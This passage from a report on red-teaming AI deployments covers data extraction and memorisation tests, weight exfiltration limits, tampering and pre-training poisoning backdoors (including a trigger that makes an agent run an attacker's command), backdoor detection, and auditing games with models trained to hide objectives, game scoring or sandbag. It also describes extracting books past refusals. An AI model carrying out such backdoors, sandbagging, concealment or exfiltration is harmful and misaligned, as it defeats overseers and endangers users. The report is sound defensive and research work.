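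Training data can leak without anyone accessing the stored copy. A model sometimes memorises passages and reproduces them when prompted, and deleting the original document doesn't remove them from the weights. If Northmoor trained its chatbot further on old conversations with the personnel department, an employee's question about sick leave might later appear in an answer to a colleague.

To measure the risk, testers add made-up strings, called canaries, to the training data. A canary might be a sentence that ends in a random six-digit number. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, along with a measure called exposure. After training, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the sentence with each possible number and sorts the numbers from most to least probable. The planted number's position in this list is its rank.

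Exposure = log2(number of possible values) − log2(rank)

With one million possible values, the first term is about 20. If the planted number has rank 1, the second term is zero and the exposure is about 20 bits, the highest possible. At rank 1,000, the second term is about 10, so the exposure is about 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when working down the model's list. At rank 1,000, an attacker needs 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of half a million when guessing at random without the model.

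A canary can score high by chance. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of 10 bits or more is about one in 1,000. A tester who plants 1,000 canaries should therefore expect about one to score that high even if the model has memorised none. For a fair comparison, the tester can also score strings generated in the same way but kept out of the training data. Planting some canaries once and others 10 or 100 times also helps, because models memorise repeated text more readily.

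An outsider may be unable to extract a string even if its exposure is high, because the tester knows the sentence around the number and can see the model's probabilities, while someone typing into a chat window usually has neither. Low exposure suggests that strings resembling the canary are hard to extract, but a real address that appears in hundreds of documents may be much easier to recover than a number that appears in one.

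### Books extracted from models

Much of the published evidence comes from attempts to recover real training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, including names and phone numbers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Those models have long since been replaced. Recent work has moved from scattered passages to whole books.

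*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined models that anyone can download. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens of a book (a token is a word or part of a word) and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model, had at least a 50% chance of doing this for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. For a 2023 Llama model of similar size, such passages covered 4.4% of the book. To reach 50% over 50 tokens, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average, which is hard to explain by good guessing.

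On some books, the newer Llama models had memorised ten times as much as the researchers had expected in the worst case. This encouraged the researchers to try extracting a whole book, and Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from only its opening words. But even the largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study.

Companies that offer models as a service can add filters and refusals, which don't protect a downloaded model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested whether they work. The researchers tried fourteen books on four services and measured how much of each book came back in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. Their results for the first Harry Potter were:

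| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past refusals first? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and the model later refused to continue |

The table doesn't rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each and make no claim about which is more robust. All four are well behind the models the same companies offer at the end of 2026. The figures are lower bounds, because the text for most books began near-verbatim and then drifted from the original, and starting again at a later chapter could bring out more. Continuing a book on Gemini typically cost less than $1, which even the weakest of RAND's attackers could afford.

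The studies of popular novels show that models can store and release very long texts, but they provide little evidence of how likely a particular person's record is to leak. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the internet, whereas a personnel letter might enter the training data once.

### The dispute over what counts as memorised

The book studies use two different standards, continuing short passages and reproducing the whole book. A model can have a high probability of continuing many passages correctly and still be unable to produce the whole book, and the 2025 study states that its measurements don't guarantee that a book can be reconstructed. Critics of the short-passage test add that anyone who can supply 50 tokens of a book already has it. That objection is stronger for secrets than for novels, because an attacker who must type in the first half of a disciplinary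 letter to recover the rest learns only the second half.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, under which a model has memorised a text only if a prompt shorter than the text can produce it. This excludes cases where the prompt supplies most of the information in the output. It could also miss what a privacy officer would call a leak, such as a model readily giving out a phone number in reply to an ordinary question that is longer than the number.

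Another difficulty is that a model can produce text it never saw, so a successful completion doesn't prove that a developer trained on one specific document. For example, a model can continue a list of consecutive numbers without having memorised that list. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates such generalisation from what a model stores about particular training examples. It estimates that models built like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed the texts that a model could complete, trained a new model without them, and found that it could still complete many of them, some of which remained in the data as near-copies or overlapping fragments.

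Courts have also considered whether models store copies of their training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the works. The rulings don't directly conflict, because they concerned different kinds of model and different laws.

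Canaries avoid most of this dispute. A random number can't come from general knowledge or a quotation on another website, so if the model ranks it far above the control strings, the planted text is the only plausible reason. But somebody has to plant the number before training, so a company that rents a finished model can use canaries only for training it adds itself.

### Why size protects the weights

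For the first three targets, a leak can be tiny. A thousand personnel records of five kilobytes each take up five megabytes, which would not stand out in an office's normal traffic. The weights of a large model take up far more space. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) argues that developers could use this difference to protect the weights by limiting how much data can leave the network where they are stored.

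Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the network lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days to copy them. If the defenders noticed on the third day, the thief would have 30 gigabytes, or 3% of the file. The limit gives the defenders time to notice the theft, but doesn't stop it by itself.

The calculation depends on several assumptions that a red team can check. Storing each number in a quarter as many bits shrinks the file to 250 gigabytes and the time to 25 days, usually with some loss of quality. Five connections with separate limits of 10 gigabytes a day let out 50 gigabytes a day, so the owner has to limit the total. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out the full terabyte on a pocket-sized disk.

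The scenario should start with the attacker already controlling an account or program on the network that holds the model's weights. Testers can use a file of random numbers of the same size instead of the real weights, and record how much of it leaves the network each day, over which connection, and when the transfer stops.

Legitimate traffic is the main obstacle to a low limit on outgoing data. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's models were generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is about 600 gigabytes a day, so a service of that size could not keep to a total limit of 10 gigabytes. A thief who controlled the servers might also try to hide parts of the weights in ordinary answers.

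*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking whether the model would have produced the answers that a server sends out. In a test on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information a thief could hide in those answers to less than 0.5% of the original amount, and it wrongly flagged about one in 10,000 legitimate outputs. In the example above, that would reduce 10 gigabytes a day to at most 50 megabytes and lengthen the theft from 100 days to about 55 years. The result covers only theft through the model's answers, and it depends on the thief not also controlling the checking system.

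Some attacks on a model's value don't need a large transfer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer of each of two older OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20, after which OpenAI and Google added defences. A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers. This copies some of the other model's behaviour without its weights, and a limit on outbound data would barely hinder it.

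### What developers have published about such tests

RAND's 2024 report recommends that red teams repeatedly attempt theft. It also lists physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world among the measures for resisting tier 5 attackers. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers have not fully implemented RAND's framework.

Anthropic announced early limits of this kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its systems limit how fast data can leave the places where it stores model weights, and they can block unusual transfers. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing a model undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. The announcement doesn't give the limit or the results of any attempt to get around it.

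*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a research network that allows outbound connections only to approved destinations. OpenAI's own red team and outside firms test the defences, but OpenAI did not say what the testers had tried to take or how far they got. An attacker might still be able to send data out through an approved destination. In EchoLeak, which involved a different setting, the data left through one of Microsoft's own approved services.

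AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) found that AI agents could copy model weights out of test systems with simple protections. The Azure team of 2020 took a model file from a real company's network, but MITRE's record doesn't mention the file's size or any limit on outbound traffic. Neither case shows whether a serious limit would stop a determined thief.

Developers have good reason to keep the exact limit secret, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it. They could still publish the attacker's starting access, the share of a dummy file that got out, and whether the team reached its goal. Without that information, an outsider can check the 100-day calculation but not whether the limit works.

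## Scenarios that tamper with the model or its instructions

A red team that can copy a model's weights may also be able to change them. In a tampering scenario, the team tries to change what a deployment does and make the change last. MITRE lists poisoned training data and manipulated models among what attackers leave behind to keep access to a system. It also notes that a business process can look fine after an attacker has altered it for their own benefit.

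A team that tampers with a model or its instructions has to show that the deployment now behaves differently for other people, whereas a team that steals data can prove it by producing a planted record. Northmoor's planners could invent a branch office and count the attack as successful if the chatbot gives an ordinary employee a false phone number for it. The false number would harm nobody, so they could leave the change in place for a week to see whether anyone noticed.

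### Five places to tamper

The table orders the points of tampering by where an attacker needs access, from the operator's own settings out to the public internet.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | How long the change lasts | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to edit the operator's settings | Until the operator restores the old text | An administrator who compares the live prompt with an approved copy |
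| Retrieval store | Permission to edit a document, or sometimes just a way to send one | Until someone removes the document and all stored copies of its text | The document's owner, or a user who knows the right answer |
| Model file | An account on a model-sharing site, if the victim downloads the wrong file; otherwise, access to the victim's storage | Until the owner installs a clean copy | Anyone who checks the file against the publisher's original |
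| Fine-tuning data | Usually inside access at the developer or a company that supplies it with data | Until the developer retrains from an earlier version | Staff who review the data, or testers who come across the behaviour |
| Pre-training data | The ability to publish text that the developer will collect | Possibly the life of the model | The developer's data filters, or testers who come across the behaviour |

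Changing the system prompt affects every new conversation, as would have happened if someone had rewritten the prompts in Lilli's database. It is also the easiest change to undo. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a substituted prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so testers who examine a model without its usual prompt may miss it. Banerjee and Aarne want suppliers to be able to prove to users which model and system prompt they are using.

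A false document in the retrieval store affects only the answers that draw on it. If someone changed Northmoor's leave policy from 25 days to 20, the chatbot would repeat the wrong figure and could cite a genuine company document as its source. Tests of the model would not reveal the change, because the model would be working correctly. The personnel department could find it in the document's edit history, but only if they had a reason to check.

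An owner can detect a substituted model file by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking regularly that the model in service matches an approved hash, and requiring more than one person to authorise a new model. Hashes are less useful during training because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Crude damage to the weights is easier to spot because the model's performance suddenly drops.

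Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. Most fine-tuning data is private, but some developers also train on users' ratings of the model's answers, and outsiders can influence those ratings. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet fine-tuning data less carefully than text from the public internet because they underestimate the threat from insiders.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, so a fault introduced there is the most expensive to remove, and the developer may have to start again. The fault could also pass to later models, because developers increasingly train new models on text generated by older ones.

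Northmoor rents its model, so it can test only the first two points itself. It depends on its supplier for the others, and it should ask what the supplier checks before releasing a new version.

### PoisonGPT and acceptance tests

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin described in *PoisonGPT* how they had altered GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. They worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where models come from. They edited a single fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, and then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, which is missing an "h".

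According to the AI Incident Database, the company's page said that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not disclose the alteration. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company made the alteration public. Outsiders could not have uploaded the model to EleutherAI's own page, so a victim would have had to overlook the letter missing from the name of the company's page.

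On ToxiGen, a standard test about toxic language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks could hardly detect such a change. The result supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of history, and anyone who asked the altered model about the moon landing would have received the wrong answer.

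Even so, a test of general knowledge might not have helped much. If one question in 1,000 concerned the moon landing, the wrong answer would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points. Buyers often run an acceptance test before putting a model into service, and a model that comfortably passed before the edit would still pass after it.

An average score can therefore show that a model is generally capable, but not that nobody has tampered with it. Buyers should compare the file's hash with the publisher's, which would have exposed PoisonGPT immediately. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher released, so it doesn't rule out tampering before release. Buyers should also check individual answers to the questions that matter most to them, which for Northmoor might include those about sick pay and dismissal. Neither check is much use against a backdoor already in the publisher's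 version, because the hash will match and the model will answer normally until the trigger appears.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could poison a model's pre-training data with a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. Researchers had previously described these attacks by the share an attacker controls, such as 0.1%. If attackers need a fixed share, large models should be harder to poison because they train on more text.

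The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. For each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also tried half and double that amount of text for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

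The researchers planted a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To detect the gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size.

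The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but had a similar effect on both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

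The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether an outsider could get such documents past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They tested only simple behaviours, and the largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne take the study as a sign that a few documents could poison a model of any size, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

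Banerjee and Aarne also use the figure of 250 to estimate how accurate a data filter would have to be. In their example, a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would then need to plant 1,000 times as much poisoned text for the same amount to get through. They estimate that this would still be only 0.00029% of the data, and conclude that filters need extraordinary accuracy.

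The same numbers are more hopeful if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. In that case, the filter has raised the number an attacker must plant from 250 to 250,000, which would be much harder to do unnoticed. But this assumes that the filter catches the attacker's documents at its usual rate. Banerjee and Aarne cite one poisoning method that got past a filter even when the filter was given an exact description of the attack. A stricter filter also removes more good text, which makes the model less capable.

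### Whether a backdoor survives later training

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested whether backdoors survive further training. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 250-document study. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included poisoned text. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages, turning it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

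This time the researchers planted a dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's program on the user's machine. As triggers, they tried both ordinary text that could already be on the user's computer and a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. The results are for 0.1% of the pre-training data being poisoned, using the more effective of the two kinds of poison they tested.

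| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived the clean training and worked more often in larger models. The 92.7% figure measures how often the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate per attempt could be much lower. For example, an attack that succeeded in only 8% of independent attempts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

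The models almost never produced the command without the trigger. On five general tests after pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. This is much better evidence than PoisonGPT that ordinary capability tests can miss tampering, because the researchers compared several models on several tests and planted a far more serious behaviour.

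The study doesn't settle whether 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in those documents. The largest model still sometimes ran the command when the share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the training data grows.

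### A government exercise in two halves

Anyone who wants to plant a backdoor in a frontier developer's model usually needs to break into the company and then corrupt the model. Both are difficult, and few teams are expert at both. The US government exercises that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would therefore test the two separately. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach training data, computing clusters and development systems. Specialists from private companies such as Gray Swan, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would start with that access and try to tamper with a model.

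The tampering exercises would take place on test infrastructure, including isolated clusters and replicas of the training process, because an attack on a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions of dollars. In the first rounds, the attackers would have full access, plenty of time and knowledge of the defences. The organisers would then take these advantages away round by round. The aim is to find out how strong the defences must be for the defenders to detect and block an attack.

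Starting with the strongest attackers suits tampering tests because so little is known about which defences work. If those attackers fail, the weaker rounds are unnecessary. If they succeed, testers can remove one of their advantages in each later round to see how much it mattered. The opposite order makes sense for ordinary intrusions, where a company can begin with an amateur and move up to more capable attackers.

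The proposal starts with one or two volunteer companies and adds two or three more in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government has designated as critical infrastructure. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons among the companies.

The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified US Department of Defense exercise held in 1997. A National Security Agency red team used publicly available tools and ordinary equipment to simulate coordinated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise showed that the defences were inadequate even against fairly simple methods, and it led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. It is a good precedent for the intrusion half of the proposal, but it offers little guidance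 on how to test tampering with a model.

Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that an attack on test infrastructure is realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, because the attack succeeds only if it survives everything that comes afterwards, and a full training run is too expensive to risk. Work by Hu and colleagues suggests that putting small models through the whole process could partly solve this problem. This would show whether a backdoor can survive a particular developer's methods, although the results might not carry over to a model hundreds of times larger.

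Splitting the exercise also creates a risk that the tampering team will assume access that no intruder could get, or overlook a route that the intruders find. The organisers could reduce this risk by running the intrusion first and giving the tampering team only the access the intruders gained.

### Blind searches for planted behaviour

If someone tampers with a model, defenders need to detect it. Researchers test whether they can by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to look for it without telling them what it is or whether it is there.

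The largest programme of this kind was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. NIST and other testers trained collections of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote software to tell them apart. The testers then ran the software on models the teams had never seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, and rounds with large language models followed in 2024.

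*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) reports the programme's final results. The teams had settled on two main methods. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights, is fast but works less well as models get bigger. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs the input that sets off the backdoor, takes much more computing power but was probably more successful.

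In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text. But the result is worrying because an unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker, as the 32-attempt measure shows.

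The detectors also raised false alarms. Clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like deliberate backdoors. Many detectors were closely tuned to the models in one round and did worse on others. The programme did not test reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion parameters. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, which is reasonable because the test cases were much smaller and simpler than current systems.

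They also report that there is still no known way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model. An owner who finds one may have to go back to an earlier version, so it is worth keeping signed copies of the model from each stage of training.

TrojAI's detectors only had to determine whether a model contained a backdoor. In 2025, Anthropic gave human investigators a more open task in an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to pursue high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

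A later game was harder because it included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at AISI and elsewhere looked for sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and could give any of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

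After up to 160 hours of work, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and got two right, which is still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

Further training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full abilities of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also improved the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This remedy would be hard to use against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the owner wouldn't know which behaviour to correct. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that learned to sandbag in another way might be harder to restore, and that one blue team is too few to estimate how often such searches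 succeed.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the search many times. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

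The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best added tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write varied text openings, which the target then continued outside its usual chat format.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool helped much with the hardest group. A good score on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an investigator would find another. TrojAI's testers saw something similar with probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The probes were almost perfect on backdoors that the testers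 had planted in one way and noticeably worse on those planted in another.

The tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse overall than the best tools that only studied its answers. This appears to conflict with Banerjee and Aarne, who consider tests of a model's answers inadequate for finding backdoors and recommend looking inside as well. The results probably differ because the investigators were looking for different things. Many of the behaviours in AuditBench appear in ordinary conversation or when someone raises the right subject. A backdoor with a secret trigger may never appear, however many questions the investigator asks, so an owner who fears one should not expect to find it in 58% of attempts.

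## Testing whether defenders notice and respond

The blue teams in the auditing games were looking for tampering that had already happened. Defenders of a running deployment may be able to stop an attacker partway through, but an exercise that records only whether the attack worked can't show whether they would do so. Suppose two companies each lose a planted personnel record. One disables the attacker's account ten minutes later, and the other never finds out. The exercise would record the same result for both, even though the second company has a much bigger problem.

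A failed attack can also mislead. The red team may have failed because the permissions were right, or because an alert analyst happened to be on shift. The permissions apply at all hours, but that analyst may not be working when a real attack comes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red team assessments for organisations that request them. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes their purpose as assessing how well an organisation detects and responds to attacks.

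### Three measures and a worked example

Time to detect is the period from the attacker's first action until a defender recognises that an attack is under way. Time to contain is the period from then until the attacker can do no further harm. Detection coverage is the share of the attacker's steps that the defenders' systems flagged.

Suppose a red team at Northmoor plays a criminal who has taken over an employee's account. The folder it attacks contains only fictional records.

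| Time | Red team | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Logs in to the chatbot | The system logs it, with no alert |
| 9:20 | Asks about a planted disciplinary record | The system logs it, with no alert |
| 9:45 | Obtains the record's reference number | The system logs it, with no alert |
| 10:30 | Starts requesting everything else in the folder | An alert appears at 10:32 |
| 11:10 | Changes an invented branch's phone number in a policy document | The system logs it, with no alert |
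| 11:15 | | An analyst opens the alert and recognises an attack |
| 11:40 | | The analyst disables the account |
| 12:30 | | The analyst finds the false number and restores the document |

The time to detect is two hours and 15 minutes. The time to contain is 25 minutes if containment means locking the attacker out, or 75 minutes if it also means stopping the chatbot from giving employees the false number. Coverage is one step in five, even though the system logged all five.

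Nobody read the alert for 43 minutes. If the analyst had opened it immediately and worked at the same speed, the account would have stopped working at 10:57, before the red team changed the document. But the red team had the record by 9:45, so reading the alert sooner would not have prevented the theft. To prevent that, Northmoor needs correct permissions, or an alert when an account retrieves a file it should not be able to read.

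A compliance website, compliancehub.wiki (2026), recommends noting separately whether an alert appeared and whether a person acted on it. Its sample record lists a containment time of 41 minutes for an attack that it also marks as "not contained", which shows why the terms need definitions.

### What to record in an AI deployment

Ordinary logs show logins, network connections and file access. These are often too little for an AI deployment. In an attack like EchoLeak, a file log might show only that the assistant opened a document on behalf of an employee who was entitled to read it. The defenders also need these records:

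| Record | What it lets defenders find out |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, with the account and time | What someone asked for and what they learned |
| The documents retrieved for each answer, and their versions | Whether a planted or altered text reached the model |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What the model did, such as sending an email |
| Changes to the system prompt, permissions and retrieval store | Who changed the deployment's behaviour, and when |
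| The model's version and, where the owner holds the file, its hash | Whether someone replaced the model |

Each request should have an identifier that appears in all of these records. Without one, Northmoor might know that the chatbot read an applicant's CV and that it contacted an unknown website, but not that reading the CV led it to contact the website. The chatbot's account should not be able to edit the records. Northmoor can't check the hash of a rented model, but it can record the version the supplier reports with each answer.

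These logs are also worth stealing, because employees may ask the chatbot about an illness or a complaint against their manager. Such a collection grows quickly, as the 46.5 million messages in Lilli's database show. Northmoor should let only a few people read the full text, and could delete it sooner than the record of which account retrieved which file. Deleting the text early protects employees but makes a slow attack harder to investigate.

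### Which attacks leave the faintest traces

Of the three objectives, tampering can leave the least evidence, especially when it happens in the training data. The attacker may publish a poisoned document months before training and never touch the developer's network, so there is no intrusion to log. Even when someone triggers the planted behavior, the defenders see only one strange answer, and models give strange answers for many other reasons. Changes to the system prompt or a policy document are easier to trace if the owner keeps a version history.

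A thief has to get the data out, so defenders can watch outgoing traffic. When the theft is too small to stand out there, such as a single salary figure in a chatbot's answer, the record of which documents the chatbot retrieved is more useful.

An attacker can sometimes find a misconfiguration without connecting to the owner's systems, by searching a public index of internet services such as the one Censys maintains. The search doesn't appear in the owner's logs, but it does no damage by itself. Using the open server does leave a trace if the owner logs requests to it, though they may have forgotten the server exists.

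### What the defenders know beforehand

Defenders who know the date of an exercise are likely to watch more closely than usual, so they would probably take longer to detect a real attack. Warning them is still useful when the exercise tests whether they have the skills and tools to respond, or when an unexpected response could be dangerous. For example, hospital staff who don't know about a test might shut down a diagnostic system.

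In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work side by side. The attackers carry out one step, both teams check what the logs and alerts showed, and the defenders adjust their tools before the attackers try again. This is a quick way to measure and improve detection coverage. For audit evidence, compliancehub.wiki recommends it over covert testing because it produces more results per hour. But purple teaming can't show how long detection would realistically take, since the defenders already know an attack is happening and roughly where to look.

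Only a no-notice exercise tests whether anyone is watching on an ordinary day. In early 2023, CISA ran one against a US federal agency using a format called SILENTSHIELD, in which the red team imitates a foreign state over a long period to measure how long it can stay on the network, then works directly with the defenders. According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, nobody noticed the red team for five months. By then, an organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the record of how the team got in.

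In another CISA format, the red team starts quietly and then deliberately makes its attack noticeable. In an assessment published by CISA (2023), the team first tried to reach a large organisation's sensitive business systems undetected. In the second phase, CISA explains, such a team tries to provoke a response from the organisation's staff, procedures or technology, so the owner learns something about the defences even if the quiet phase sets off no alarms. Northmoor's red team could do something similar by requesting one planted record, then ten, then the whole folder, and noting when somebody reacts.

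No-notice exercises need a few informed people who can stop the test and keep the defenders from calling the police. They also cost more, because the red team may move slowly for weeks. Purple teaming is a sensible first step for most AI deployments, since an owner who isn't recording retrieved documents or tool calls can tell without a covert exercise that the defenders will miss them.

### CISA's two organisations

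On August 25, 2026, CISA published an advisory, *A Tale of Two SOCs*, about two red team assessments it had run at the same time with similar methods. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that monitors alerts. Both assessments targeted ordinary office networks, business systems and cloud accounts rather than AI systems, but few published exercises compare defenders this directly.

At Organisation A, in the government services and facilities sector, the red team found a web application that still had its default passwords, used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, and gained access to four workstations. From there it took control of the domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers, and reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources. It also read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed. Starks (2026) reports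 in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the emails showed the defenders were receiving low- and medium-severity alerts about the attack but not responding to them.

At Organisation B, in the water sector, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and defenders isolated their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. This cut off the red team's access, so a few staff who knew about the test gave it the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The red team then also took over the domain and reached business systems and cloud resources. The defenders caught it again when it reached a computer at the edge of the control network for the physical equipment.

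| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Domain taken over | Yes, from the initial phishing | Yes, but only after staff restored the team's access |
| Response to the first intrusion | None | Isolated the workstations within 20 minutes |
| Later responses | None | Isolated a further computer and blocked a compromised account |

CISA's red team compromised both organisations, so a report on the attack alone would have given them the same result. The headline of The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) is slightly misleading, because Organisation A's software did detect some of the activity. Thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe, buried the genuine alerts. Analysts looked into one genuine alert but dismissed it because they couldn't find out who owned the server. According to compliancehub.wiki, the alerts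 that exposed the attack at Organisation B were only of medium severity, so severity ratings don't explain why the outcomes differed.

CISA attributes the gap mainly to people and procedures. Organisation A had several security teams that couldn't see one another's tools, and its analysts had little authority to act. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, also lists too much technology and blind spots in the cloud among the problems CISA identified. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two organisations isn't enough to prove it. The phishing emails at Organisation A came from an internal address, which may have made them harder to spot. Organisation B's quick initial response didn't prevent the later takeover of its domain, so its coverage was probably much weaker in the middle of the attack than at the beginning.

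The lesson about false alarms applies especially to AI deployments, because employees often ask chatbots clumsy or odd questions. A filter that flags every suspicious prompt could leave Northmoor's analysts in the same position as Organisation A's.

### The US exercises on AI incidents

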